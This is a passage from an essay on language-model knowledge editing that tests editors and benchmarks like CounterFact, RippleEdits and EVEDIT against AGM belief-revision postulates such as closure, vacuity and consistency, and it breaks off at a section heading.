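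Parikh rejects the two supplementary postulates, and his own operation can violate superexpansion. Let K = Cn({a, ¬b}), let p be "¬a or b" and let q be "a or b". Since p∧q is equivalent to b, revising by it replaces ¬b with b and keeps a. But p contradicts K and involves both atoms, so revising by p discards both beliefs. Adding q afterwards gives b but does not restore a. K*(p∧q) therefore contains a but (K*p)+q does not, which violates superexpansion.

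This conflict comes from Parikh's operation, not from axiom P. According to Aravanis and colleagues, Peppas and three co-authors showed in 2015 that the axiom is consistent with all eight AGM postulates. They also distinguished a weak reading of the axiom from a strong one. On the weak reading, beliefs about the unaffected subject stay the same, but they may influence how the agent revises the affected part. The strong reading also forbids that influence. Locality needs only the weak reading, since it measures whether unrelated answers changed.

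Axiom P also implies that the order of two revisions does not matter if they concern separate subjects, which would be useful in an editor that makes many changes. But the axiom conflicts with each of Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl's rules, the best-known rules for series of revisions.

An agent can keep as many beliefs as possible and still violate Parikh's postulate, as Makinson and Kourousias (2006) show in *Respecting relevance in belief change*. Let a be "Mira works in Lyon" and b be "Osman works in Porto", and let K = Cn({a, b}). An agent who has to give up a can keep "a if and only if b", which is in K only because a and b both are. The agent must then give up b, because b and "a if and only if b" together imply a. The result is one of the largest subsets of K that do not imply a, yet the agent has lost an unrelated belief. Makinson and Kourousias avoid this by first rewriting K as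 a set of sentences that each use letters from only one group of the finest splitting, and then applying an AGM operation to that set.

They do not think every agent should respect Parikh's criterion. Someone may have good reason to hold on to "a if and only if b" more firmly than to b. They also find it hard to justify in theory treating atoms as the only things that matter, though doing so can be convenient for computation.

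In the Mira example, the result of revision depends heavily on the choice of atoms. Let the atoms be "Mira works in Lyon" and "Mira works in Turin". K contains the first sentence and the negation of the second, and these two beliefs imply that she does not work in both cities. K therefore splits, with each atom in its own group. When the agent learns that Mira works in Turin, axiom P requires the agent to keep the belief that Mira works in Lyon. The agent has to conclude that Mira works in both cities and give up the one-city rule.

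Different atoms give the expected result. Parikh describes a parent who believes two children went to a film together and are not home yet. The parent can treat "both are home or neither is" as an atom and keep believing the children are together after learning that one is home. For Mira, we can use the atoms "Mira works in exactly one of Lyon and Turin" and "Mira works in Turin". Axiom P then protects the first belief, and the agent infers that she no longer works in Lyon.

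A language with predicates raises the opposite problem. "Works in" is one symbol that occurs in beliefs about both Mira and Osman, so the two beliefs can never be in separate groups, and axiom P does not protect Osman's workplace. Many locality prompts share even more with the edit. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* uses the edit prompt "Tim Cook, who works for" and the locality prompt "Kevan Parekh, who works for", which share both the relation and the old object. To defend locality on such prompts with Parikh's criterion, a tester has to add the reasonable assumption that each person's employer is a separate subject.

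### Relations with several objects

Some relations allow several correct objects. Suppose a model accepts that Mira is a chemist, and an edit adds that she is a novelist. People can have two professions, so unless the model's other beliefs rule this out, the new fact is compatible with the old one, and vacuity requires the edited model to accept both.

CounterFact's efficacy score counts an edit as successful only if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. If the edited model completes "Mira's profession is" with "chemist" (the old object) at probability 0.45 and "novelist" (the new one) at 0.40, it may well accept both facts, but the edit fails. An editor that removes every association between Mira and chemistry passes, although it violates vacuity. The locality score does not detect this loss because it uses prompts about other people.

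The Balada edit is a real case of this kind. A composer can work in both Pittsburgh and Paris over a career, and the prompts are about where people were employed but give no date. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* uses a stricter test of efficacy, which counts an edit as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens include the new object and leave out the old one. This test catches models that give the new answer and then return to the old one. But for a person with two employers, it also fails a model that correctly names both.

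A defender of these scores could reply that the edit request means "replace", not "add", so the model should accept that Mira is a novelist and not a chemist. That sentence contradicts K, so success requires the model to give up the old profession, and vacuity no longer applies. This is a fair reading of the notation that turns (s, r, o) into (s, r, o*), but the prompt and target answer that an editor usually receives do not include the negation of the old fact. Benchmarks should state whether an edit means "replace" or "add".

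*Precise Localization of Memories* divides locality into two scores. One of them, "forgetfulness", measures whether the edited model keeps the original objects of a relation that allows several. RippleEdits includes similar tests. For compatible edits, these tests measure vacuity directly, and an editor that always replaces the old object does badly on them but well on the CounterFact score. A tester should first check that the unedited model accepts that the relation allows several objects. If the model rules out anyone having two professions, for example, an edit that adds a second profession conflicts with the first.

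Vacuity may also be the wrong demand when an edit records a change in the world. Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed a separate operation for such changes, called update, with its own postulates. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern describe its counterpart of inclusion and vacuity as weaker, because it requires beliefs to stay the same only if the agent already believes the new sentence. Suppose an agent believes that exactly one of Mira and Osman works in Turin, and then hears that Mira works there. If this is news about an unchanged world, expansion rightly yields that Osman does not. But if Mira has just moved there, her move gives no information about Osman. Update treats each possibility separately. If Mira already worked in Turin, nothing changes, and if Osman did, both now work there. The agent must therefore give up "exactly one", even though the new sentence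 contradicted nothing. Friedman and Halpern point out that much of the difference disappears if every sentence carries a date, because "Mira worked in Lyon in 2025" stays true after she moves. An undated edit about a new prime minister is therefore a poor test of vacuity.

### What do locality prompts leave out?

Vacuity requires keeping every old belief when an edit is compatible with them, but locality prompts test only a few kinds of belief. CounterFact's prompts cover other subjects that share the edited fact's original object. Fang and colleagues describe ZsRE's locality questions as clearly separate in meaning from its edits. Even on these easy questions, AlphaEdit's locality on Llama 3 fell from 0.89 after 100 edits to 0.78 after 1,000.

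*UniEdit* (2025) defines three kinds of locality by their overlap with the edit:

| Name in *UniEdit* | What should stay the same | Example for the Mira edit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject specificity | Other facts about the edited subject | Where Mira was born |
| Relation specificity | The same relation for other subjects | Where Osman works |
| Object specificity | Other facts about the new object | Which country Turin is in |

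*Precise Localization of Memories* uses "relation specificity" for tests of the subject's other attributes, which *UniEdit* calls "subject specificity". The same name can therefore refer to different tests.

An edit should change the answers to some other questions about the same subject. *UniEdit*'s formula for subject specificity covers every relation except the edited one. Taken literally, it requires the model's answer about which country Mira works in to stay the same. But if the model still accepts that Turin is in Italy, closure requires it to accept that she works in Italy. A benchmark has to exclude such consequences before treating the other facts about Mira as fixed. Her birthplace can be treated as fixed, as long as the model does not infer birthplaces from workplaces.

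Ordinary locality prompts also don't mention the edit. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with CounterFact+, a version of CounterFact that puts the edited fact before the unrelated prompts. For the Mira edit, such a prompt would read "Mira works in Turin. Osman works in". The new prompts revealed side effects that the original ones had missed. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured how far an edit moved the model's whole next-token distribution. That measure is stricter than any AGM postulate, because probabilities can shift without changing what the model accepts.

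*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports results for prompts that mention the edited subject, using 1,683 facts from CounterFact and GPT-J edited with ROME. The edited model wrongly gave the new object in more than half of the cases. These are the average probabilities it assigned to the two answers:

| Type of prompt | New object (wrong here) | Correct answer |
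|---|---|---|
| Another fact about the edited subject | 48.4% | 3.3% |
| A question about another subject, after a mention of the edited one | 24.9% | 10.5% |

MEMIT and PMET had the same problem. The errors on other facts about the subject suggest that ROME tied the new object to the subject in general instead of to one relation. Since the edits were counterfactual, most of them probably conflicted with what GPT-J accepted, so the errors need not violate inclusion or vacuity. Axiom P would forbid the errors if each fact about a person counted as a separate topic.

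A prompt that repeats the edited fact can test inclusion and vacuity even when the edit contradicted the model's earlier beliefs. If the edit worked, K*p is consistent and already contains p, so revising by p again changes nothing, and (K*p)*p = K*p. If the edited model answers "Porto" to a question about Osman with no text before it, it should still answer "Porto" when the prompt first states that Mira works in Turin. If it switches to "Turin", either it has revised its beliefs wrongly or the added text has distorted its answer without changing any belief.

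As a control to help separate these explanations, the tester can give the unedited model a sentence it already accepts, such as "Mira works in Lyon", and then ask where Osman works. If the model answers "Lyon", it is easily distracted by any city in the prompt, and the same mistake after an edit is weak evidence against the editor.

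## Which postulate does portability test?

Portability tests closure, but it also assumes that certain old beliefs survive the edit. No postulate guarantees this when the edit conflicts with what the model accepts. Suppose a tester edits a model to accept "Mira works in Turin" (p) and then asks which country she works in. The expected answer is Italy, but deriving "Mira works in Italy" (r) from p also requires "Turin is in Italy" (b). Success puts p in K*p, and closure then requires r to be there if b is still there, but not if b has been given up.

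For a compatible edit, portability tests vacuity. As we saw with probe sets, a model that accepted b before the edit but does not accept r afterwards has violated vacuity, whether or not it still accepts b.

In the conflicting version, where the model starts out believing that Mira works in Lyon, no AGM postulate requires it to keep b. Full meet revision discards b along with almost everything else. A less drastic agent could also lose b if it held its old belief that Mira works in France more firmly than its beliefs about geography. On learning that she works in Turin, it would conclude that Turin is in France. This agent ranks one world in which Turin is a French city above every other world in which Mira works in Turin. Revisions that follow a ranking of worlds satisfy all eight AGM postulates, so "France" is a permissible answer. A benchmark can reasonably exclude such an agent, because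 a person's change of job is no reason to revise which country a city is in, but it then tests that added assumption as well as closure.

A tester can separate the two by asking about b again after the edit. If the unedited model accepted b, the answers show the following violations:

| After the edit, the model accepts | Conflicting edit | Compatible edit |
|---|---|---|
| p and b, but not r | Closure | Closure and vacuity |
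| p, but neither b nor r | None | Vacuity |
| b, but neither p nor r | Success | Success and vacuity |

A portability score counts all of these as the same failure.

### Deduction anchors

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, made the choice of surviving beliefs part of the definition of an edit. Their "deduction anchor" is a set A of old beliefs that stay true throughout the edit, such as "Turin is in Italy". If E is the set of new facts, the "editing boundary" is everything that follows from A and E together. The edit removes the set D of old beliefs that the boundary contradicts, then adds E and draws the consequences:

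D = {k ∈ K : ¬k ∈ Cn(A ∪ E)}

Edited belief set = Cn((K \ D) ∪ E)

Here K \ D is K without the sentences in D. A consistency condition also requires that the beliefs in K \ D not imply anything whose negation is in the boundary.

For language models, they replace Cn with a model's judgement. A sentence counts as a consequence of a set if a model with the whole set in its prompt gives the right completion a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is below 0.5. This is practical, but it isn't a consequence operator in the AGM sense, because adding premises never removes a consequence from Cn, whereas a longer prompt can lower the probability of the right completion.

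Thresholds also do not guarantee the closed belief set that the definition assumes, as the lottery problem showed. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) gives an example of a threshold-based revision that satisfies success and inclusion but violates closure.

According to Liu, Yu and colleagues, most work on editing has implicitly used an empty anchor. In the Mira example, K contains "Mira works in Lyon" and the one-city rule. "Mira works in Turin" contradicts the two together but neither alone, so with an empty anchor the edit removes neither. The result contains all three sentences, and every sentence of the language follows from them. Liu, Yu and colleagues call this "knowledge explosion" and prove that an empty anchor fails for every edit that contradicts two old beliefs together but neither alone.

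They find the opposite fault in the benchmark RippleEdits, which in their view includes in the anchor every old belief that E alone does not contradict. The anchor then contains both "Mira works in Lyon" and the one-city rule, so it is inconsistent with E. They conclude that this, too, makes knowledge explode, but their proof assumes that the anchor survives the removal step, and under their own formula it does not. An inconsistent boundary contains the negation of every old belief, so D is the whole of K. The edit removes all of it and leaves Cn(E), which is full meet revision. The largest anchor is still a bad choice, because it makes the model forget everything.

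An anchor between these extremes works well if K is a short list. In the Mira example, the anchor can contain all five sentences except "Mira works in Lyon". The edit then removes only that sentence, and the result includes "Mira works in Italy".

If K is closed, as the definition assumes, the problem returns. Let l be "Mira works in Lyon", which the boundary contradicts, and let s be any sentence that the boundary neither implies nor contradicts, such as "it will rain in Porto tomorrow". K contains both l ∨ s and l ∨ ¬s because both follow from l. The boundary contradicts neither, because it would have to imply ¬s to contradict the first and s to contradict the second. Both therefore stay in K \ D, and together they imply l, so the consistency condition fails. For a conflicting edit of a closed K, the condition can hold only if, for every sentence in the language, the boundary implies either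 that sentence or its negation. Anchors therefore make sense for a belief base rather than a closed set, and a benchmark should state its anchor as a list of sentences.

Liu, Yu and colleagues looked for the effect of missing anchors in real models. They put sentences of the form "A is located near to B", with A and B in different countries, before the prompt "A is located in the country of". The probability of the model's top answer fell, and seemed to fall further in models that reason better. I think this drop is closer to good sense, though they treat it as damage. Nearby cities need not be in the same country, and an agent who cannot tell which of two old beliefs to give up may suspend judgement on both, as many partial meet revisions do.

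As a remedy, they replace the bare fact with a description of an event. They used GPT-3.5 to discard the CounterFact edits that could never happen and to write a story for each of the remaining 15,157. One edit changes the instrument of the musician Toko Yasuda from violin to piano. In the story, she was a professional violinist until 2023, discovered the piano in 2024 and is preparing a solo concert for 2025. The story makes a conflicting edit largely compatible with the old fact, in large part because of the dates, since she could have played the violin until 2023 and taken up the piano in 2024. For compatible edits, inclusion and vacuity leave no choice of anchor.

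Each story comes with five questions, one of which, such as how many hours a day Yasuda practises, should be answered "I don't know". This question tests one case of inclusion, because neither the story nor the model's old beliefs support an answer. A model fine-tuned to recite the story before answering, and to say when the story does not settle a question, identified only 26% to 32% of the unanswerable questions. On the other questions, an automatic evaluator rated agreement with the story in text completion at 0.32 for the unedited Llama 2, 0.33 for ROME and MEMIT, 0.51 for the fine-tuned model and 0.73 for a model with the story in its prompt. The score for the prompted model dropped to 0.43 when the prompt contained 59 stories at once.

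### The six question types of RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced the RippleEdits benchmark in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They took facts from the knowledge base Wikidata and wrote rules and question templates by hand for 54 relations. Their running example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Adding a sibling contradicts nothing, but many other edits in the benchmark replace one object with another, so the last column covers both cases.

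| Question type | What should hold after the edit | Postulate it samples |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is Carminowe's sibling | Closure, given a rule about the relation |
| Compositionality I | The profession of Prince's sibling is Carminowe's profession | Closure, if the belief about Carminowe survives |
| Compositionality II | The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records is Carminowe | Closure, if the belief that Prince founded it survives |
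| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson's sibling is Carminowe | Closure, if the belief that both names refer to one man survives |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | Vacuity |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | Inclusion and vacuity for compatible edits, no postulate for conflicting ones |

Logical generalization is the purest test of closure when the rule is part of the relation's meaning. Being siblings is symmetric by definition, so a tester can build this rule into Cn, and no background belief has to survive the edit. Other rules in the benchmark are weaker. The table lists Prince's mother as a fact that the edit should leave unchanged. But in describing how they generated the questions, Cohen and colleagues give a rule that siblings have the same mother, under which Prince would acquire Carminowe's. An agent who learns that the two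 are brothers can give up its belief about Prince's mother, give up its belief about Carminowe's, or conclude that they are half-brothers. AGM permits all three, and the choice determines which question counts as a consequence and which as an unrelated fact.

Preservation matches vacuity well in principle, but the scoring is lenient. The prompt asks for an object of the relation other than the new one, and the model passes if it names any of the original objects. An editor that erased all but one of Prince's other siblings from a model would still get full marks, although vacuity requires keeping them all.

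Before scoring, Cohen and colleagues kept only edits after which the model gave the new fact, and only questions for which the unedited model knew the facts involved. For example, before asking about someone's new siblings, they checked that the model could name the new mother's children. The share of questions that passed ranged from 29% for GPT-2 on recent facts to 94% for GPT-3 on facts about popular subjects. The first filter separates closure from success. The second establishes that b was in K, but because it comes before the edit, it cannot show that b is still in K*p. Hase and colleagues overlook this second filter when they write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work on editing had considered a model's background beliefs.

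Filtering also makes editors harder to compare. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same six types to 100 edits and reports a correction that makes many more edits succeed. The logical generalization score appears to fall with the correction, but the scores with and without it cover different sets of successful edits. On the few edits that succeeded in both cases, the score did not fall.

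The 2023 results are now history, since all the models are old. These are accuracies on GPT-2, averaged over the three parts of the benchmark:

| Editor | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |

MEND trains a second network to turn each requested edit into a change of weights. Subject aliasing was much easier, with every editor scoring at least 86.8% on every model. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" gave the best overall results, beating ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Supposing something is not the same as believing it, so this is weaker evidence about revision than about reasoning. Even with this prompt, GPT-3 scored only 31% to 69% on logical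 generalization, which *ChainEdit* (2025) also describes as the hardest of the types.

Many of the failures were abstentions. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures for each of several combinations of editor and model. For LLaMA with the fact in its prompt, 71% were replies such as "unknown", 18% were wrong objects or unrelated text, and 11% were the old answer. With ROME, 45% were abstentions. Cohen and colleagues group abstentions with wrong answers as erroneous changes to the model's knowledge. After a conflicting edit, though, an agent is right to abstain on r if it has given up b, but not if it still accepts b. Nobody asked about b after the edit, so we cannot tell how many of these abstentions violated closure.

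### Consequences that are only probable

The starkest portability result comes from an experiment where Hase and colleagues compared an edited model with a Bayesian reasoner. They built an artificial world from 100,000 Wikidata facts with ten relations, paired so that one fact makes another more likely. For example, where someone studied affects their occupation, and their place of birth affects their citizenship. From this world they generated a corpus of 204 million tokens. For each fact, the corpus contains ten plain sentences, at least six of which name the right object. It also contains sentences with "and", "or", "not", "is true" and "is false".

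They trained a model with 83 million parameters on this corpus until it had memorized more than 90% of the facts. The Bayesian reasoner learned from the same corpus by counting. To find the probability that someone is an architect, it considers every place where that person may have studied, weights each place by its probability, and adds up the shares of architects among the people who studied there:

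P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation ∣ school) × P(school)

An edit gives the reasoner just enough evidence to make the new fact at least 95% probable. The language model receives the same fact through 40 steps of fine-tuning, which change its weights slightly. One edit changed the writer Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model did not make this change.

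In some of the 5,000 test cases, the edit should change the answer to a related question. In those cases, the model gave the new fact on the edit prompt 100% of the time, but its agreement with the reasoner on the related question fell from 97% before the edit to 1% after it. Its average error in probability on the related questions rose from 0.34 to 0.59. Its answers about other people hardly changed.

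Almost none of this is evidence against closure. Studying at San Salvador University makes a career in politics more likely in this world but does not entail it. An agent that learned where Coates studied and still believed she was a producer would score close to zero on these questions without violating any AGM postulate. If the edit were consistent with the agent's existing beliefs, vacuity would even require the agent to keep that belief. The 1% result does fail the Bayesian standard, which requires evidence to shift probabilities.

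Hase and colleagues also measured logical coherence, which is closer to the closure postulate. Each figure is the average gap, over all edits, between two probabilities that should be equal. A is the edited sentence and B is another sentence chosen at random.

| Probabilities that should be equal | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A, and "A is true" | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| A, and one minus "not A" | 0.22 | 0.23 |
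| "A and B", and the product of A and B | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| "A or B", and the sum of A and B minus their product | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The last two lines are laws of probability only if A and B are independent, which is a fair approximation for a random B. The first line bears most directly on closure. The edit raised the probability of the new object without a matching rise in the probability that the finished sentence is true, and a model that accepts a sentence but not its truth has failed to draw an immediate inference. On the other lines, the errors were already large before any edit. The model had memorized sentences with "and", "or" and "not" without learning what the words mean, so these errors come from its training, and their stability after the edit is not evidence that the editor works well. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

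Probable consequences are harder to label in real data. Hase and colleagues ask what probability a model should assign to a newly discovered species being venomous after it learns that the species is a vertebrate. Experts may reasonably disagree, and averaging their answers can yield a number that none of them would defend.

In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) mine rules from data instead of using human labels. They find the people and things named in an existing benchmark's questions, collect facts about them from the knowledge base DBpedia, and run AMIE3, a program that searches those facts for rules, meaning recurring patterns. A language model then writes questions from the rules. They apply this method to 831 questions from the benchmark MLaKE and 961 from MQuAKE, a 2023 benchmark whose questions chain several facts.

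One of the rules is that if X is married to Y and X is a citizen of Z, then Y has the nationality of Z. After an edit that changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from the United Kingdom to Australia, the model is supposed to change her husband's nationality too. But although spouses usually share a citizenship, there are many exceptions. "Hobson is Australian" implies that her husband is Australian only if the model believes the rule has no exceptions and keeps that belief through the edit. Most people would go on believing that he is British, and a model that does the same violates no postulate.

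The scores are low throughout. These are for the MLaKE questions, measured by word overlap with the expected answer (F1, out of 100):

| Editor and model | Edited facts | Questions from rules |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 medium | 16.36 | 8.67 |
| ROME, GPT-2 large | 10.23 | 6.08 |
| Constrained fine-tuning, GPT-2 large | 24.58 | 0.45 |
| Knowledge Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 14.26 |

The abstract reports a gap of up to 24 points between scores on edited facts and scores on their consequences, a figure that comes from the fine-tuning row. The results do not support its conclusion that existing editors insert facts accurately. The best score on the edited facts was 24.58, and on MQuAKE neither ROME nor fine-tuning produced a single exact match. If the edits mostly failed, answers to questions about their consequences provide little evidence about closure.

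In the last row, Knowledge Neurons, which changes the few neurons most active for a fact, scored ten times higher on the supposed consequences than on the edits. Many of the questions probably do not depend on the edit, which would explain this better than Moteu Ngoli and colleagues' interpretation that the method generalizes well. Their published samples include "What is Carl Sagan's occupation?", with the answer "author", generated from a rule that if two items share a thumbnail image, one is the main topic of the other. An unedited model could answer that, but the tables contain no scores for unedited models. Mining rules makes it easy to write questions for a new subject area, but someone still has to separate the rules that hold without exception from the coincidences.

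### How well do recent editors do?

Recent editors still do much worse on the consequences of an edit than on the edited fact itself. Ren and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's efficacy was between 0.75 and 0.86 with 1 to 100 edits, while its portability was between 0.10 and 0.16. MEMIT's portability was in much the same range, and WISE's never exceeded 0.08. These figures need some caution, because AlphaEdit's locality was only about 0.12 after a single edit, and one edit is unlikely to destroy most of a model's unrelated knowledge. Strict scoring, or questions that the unedited model could not answer either, probably lowered both portability and locality.

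*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* reports two portability scores for Llama 3.1 after a long series of edits. The paper's own editor, GLIME, scored 0.633 on multiple-choice questions and 0.184 on questions that chain facts, while AlphaEdit scored 0.434 and 0.079. The multiple-choice questions are about the edited fact itself, so only the chained questions test consequences. AlphaEdit's low score on the chained questions may come partly from lost edits. It retained 60% of the new facts when the model wrote freely. If a question chained three edited facts and losses were independent, all three would be available only about 22% of the time. GLIME retained 83%, which would make all three available about 57% of the time. Its score of 0.184 is far below that, so the edited model must often have retained the facts but failed to combine them.

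Letting the model reason before it answers seems to help. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor for models that look up a stored vector for each short sequence of words. The editor changes only those vectors. Its efficacy was 99.5% on CounterFact and 97.3% on ZsRE. On MQuAKE, with step-by-step reasoning, the editor was nearly three times as accurate as its best rival.

Another approach is to give the editor the anchor. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), each request comes with lists of the other facts that must change and the facts that must stay. On 200 questions from MQuAKE, this editor beat the strongest alternative by a relative 6.3% on chains of two facts and 15.8% on chains of four. The comparison is fair because all the editors received the same lists. But the score only measures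 whether the new answer is more probable than the old one, which is too weak a standard for acceptance. The editor also needs someone to list the other facts that must change, which leaves part of the revision to the user.

These numbers are hard to compare. Lee and colleagues, for example, ask questions one step from the edit and score them with teacher forcing. A low score on single steps is much stronger evidence against closure than a low score on chains of four facts, but both can be reported as "portability".

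### Does closure demand too much?

A defender of today's editors could object that closure is an impossible standard. As Almeida and Casals note, a closed belief set is infinite. An agent that satisfied closure would be logically omniscient, believing every theorem that follows from its axioms as soon as it accepted them. Even trying to satisfy closure would be unwise, because an agent has other goals and tracing the implications of each new fact takes time away from them. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of "coherence at all cost". People stop thinking when their conclusions are good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing.

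One reply uses Levi's interpretation of a belief set as a list of commitments. Anyone who accepts that Mira works in Turin and that Turin is in Italy is committed to her working in Italy, even if they have never thought about it. An agent may fail to live up to a commitment, just as a person may fail to keep a promise.

The reply keeps closure as a norm but changes what a portability score can show. A set of commitments is closed by definition, so no answer from a model could violate closure. A wrong answer shows that the model has not met one of its commitments. If we instead take K*p to be the sentences that the model's outputs support, closure becomes testable, but every finite system violates it somewhere, so finding a violation is uninteresting in itself. On either reading, the useful question is how much reasoning a consequence requires and whether the model had the means to do it.

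The objection is strong for long chains and weak for short ones. A model that cannot link four facts in a single reply may have needed more steps, and if it reaches the right answer when it reasons aloud, it could derive the commitment. The result therefore depends on how much reasoning the model is allowed. Hase and colleagues complain that researchers do not hold the amount of computation fixed when they compare editors, and a score obtained with pages of reasoning should not be compared directly with one obtained from a single token. But a model that accepts p and b when asked about each, and still denies r with both sentences in its prompt, has failed at one easy step. If the unedited model could name the country where Osman works, limited reasoning cannot explain why the edited model fails to do the same for Mira.

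## Why does no standard metric test consistency?

Standard metrics don't test consistency because their prompts elicit the object of a relation, never a judgment about whether a sentence is false. The consistency postulate requires K*p to be consistent whenever p is, so a model that accepts both the new fact p and its denial ¬p violates it. A tester has to ask the model about both p and ¬p to detect this. *FisherEdit* (2026) and *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, still define efficacy, paraphrase generalization and locality using only prompts without "not".

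### A contradictory model with perfect scores

In the conflicting version of the Mira example, the model starts out believing that she works in Lyon. Suppose that an editor leaves the weights alone and adds a filter, which recognizes any request to name the city or country where Mira works, however someone words it. The filter answers "Turin" or "Italy" and passes every other prompt to the original model. The edited model then behaves as follows:

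- It completes "Mira works in" with "Turin", so efficacy is 100%.
- It completes "The city where Mira works is" with "Turin", so paraphrase generalization is 100%.
- It still completes "Osman works in" with "Porto", so locality is 100%.
- It names Italy as the country where Mira works, so even portability is 100%.
- Asked whether it is true or false that Mira works in Turin, it answers "false", because that question reaches the original model.

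The model accepts p and ¬p, and no score drops.

Standard prompts catch some contradictions by accident. If the model answered "Lyon" to one of the paraphrases, its answers would place Mira in two cities while it accepted that a person works in only one, and its paraphrase score would fall. But the score would fall just as far if the model answered "I don't know", which violates closure without contradicting anything.

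Locality gives no warning of the contradiction, because language models that contradict themselves do not go on to accept everything. A closed belief set that contained p and ¬p would also put Osman in every city in the world. The filtered model violates closure as well as consistency, and its answers about Osman stay the same. Perfect scores can hide other damage too. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits in a row with each of five combinations of model and editor. Three of the edited models fell to chance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while edit success stayed at 1.00 and locality showed no sign of damage.

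Some papers report a score named "consistency", but it may not test logical consistency. In *MetaKE* (2026), the score measures how closely the vocabulary of the model's text matches that of a Wikipedia passage about the new object, so a model could score well while denying the new fact. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues suggest that a low score on their rule-based questions may mean that an edit disrupted the model's "logical coherence", but a model can miss a consequence of an edit without contradicting itself.

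*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the postulate. Its "conflict rate" is the share of queries on which an edited model supports statements that cannot both be true. The paper also sorts edited models' failures on open-ended questions into six overlapping types, and 30% of the failures involved a contradiction between the new fact and related knowledge. Its example of a conflict is a model that calls Paris the capital of Germany in one context and the capital of France in another. Those two statements contradict each other only if no city can be the capital of two countries, so a tester has to state that rule as well.

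### Adding "not" to the edit and the question

The most extensive test of whether edited models respect "not" comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* They ran nine editors on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets in batches of 100. The editors were MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PMET, PRUNE, RECT, EMMET, AdaEdit, NAMET and MEMIT-LTI. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Liu, Xu and colleagues wrote each edit and each question in two forms, one ending in "is" and the other in "is not", and tested all four combinations. They recorded how often the model gave the target, "English", as its exact answer. These are the results for MEMIT on Llama 3:

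| Edit | Question | CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE | Wiki-Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | "is" | 98.2% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| "is" | "is not" | 69.4% | 87.0% | 60.0% | 6.2% |
| "is not" | "is not" | 97.8% | 94.8% | 95.6% | 73.7% |
| "is not" | "is" | 81.5% | 83.5% | 79.0% | 43.6% |

The other editors produced similar results. After a positive edit, Llama 3 gave the target as the answer to between 66.9% and 76.7% of negated questions on CounterFact, and Qwen2.5 did so for between 52.2% and 74.5%.

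Liu, Xu and colleagues blame the way these editors work. All nine change the weights so that the model's internal state at one decisive token, usually the last token of the subject's name, leads to the new object. That objective doesn't teach the model when not to give the new object. They compare this to an adversarial attack, in which adding a little noise to a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon.

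The models process text from left to right, so the internal state at "Darrieux" cannot depend on whether "not" comes later. An edit at that token therefore has the same effect there for both questions, and any difference between the answers must come from how the model processes later tokens.

Each combination is relevant to different postulates. Let p be "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", and suppose the unedited model accepts that her mother language is French and that she has only one.

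| Edit | Question | What it means if the model gives the target |
|---|---|---|
| p | "is" | It accepts p, as success requires. |
| p | "is not" | It accepts ¬p. This violates consistency if it also accepts p, and success if it does not. |
| ¬p | "is not" | It accepts ¬p, as success requires. |
| ¬p | "is" | It accepts p. This violates inclusion, and also consistency if it accepts ¬p, or success if it does not. |

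Inclusion applies to the last row because ¬p contradicts nothing the model believes. The model already believes that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English, so the edit should change nothing.

Consistency violations depend on pairs of answers, which the published averages do not show directly, but the averages do set a minimum for how often violations occur. After positive edits on CounterFact, MEMIT's model gave the target on 98.2% of positive questions and 69.4% of negated ones, so it gave the target on both for at least 67.6% of edits. After negated edits, the minimum is 79.3%. On Wiki-Counterfact, the scores after positive edits are 77.5% and 6.2%, so the model may never have contradicted itself in this way.

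Wiki-Counterfact is a serious exception to the claim by Liu, Xu and colleagues that all nine editors "collapse entirely" on all four datasets. They also write that scores on mismatched pairs of edit and question are usually higher on Wiki-Counterfact than on the other datasets, but their tables show much lower scores. None of the nine editors gave the new object on more than 8.2% of its negated questions on Llama 3, or 14.8% on Qwen2.5. When they compared likelihoods instead, MEMIT's model still ranked the new object above the old one on 80.3% of the negated questions, though it usually wrote something other than the new object. Nobody has explained why this dataset differs.

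### How much of the fault is the editor's?

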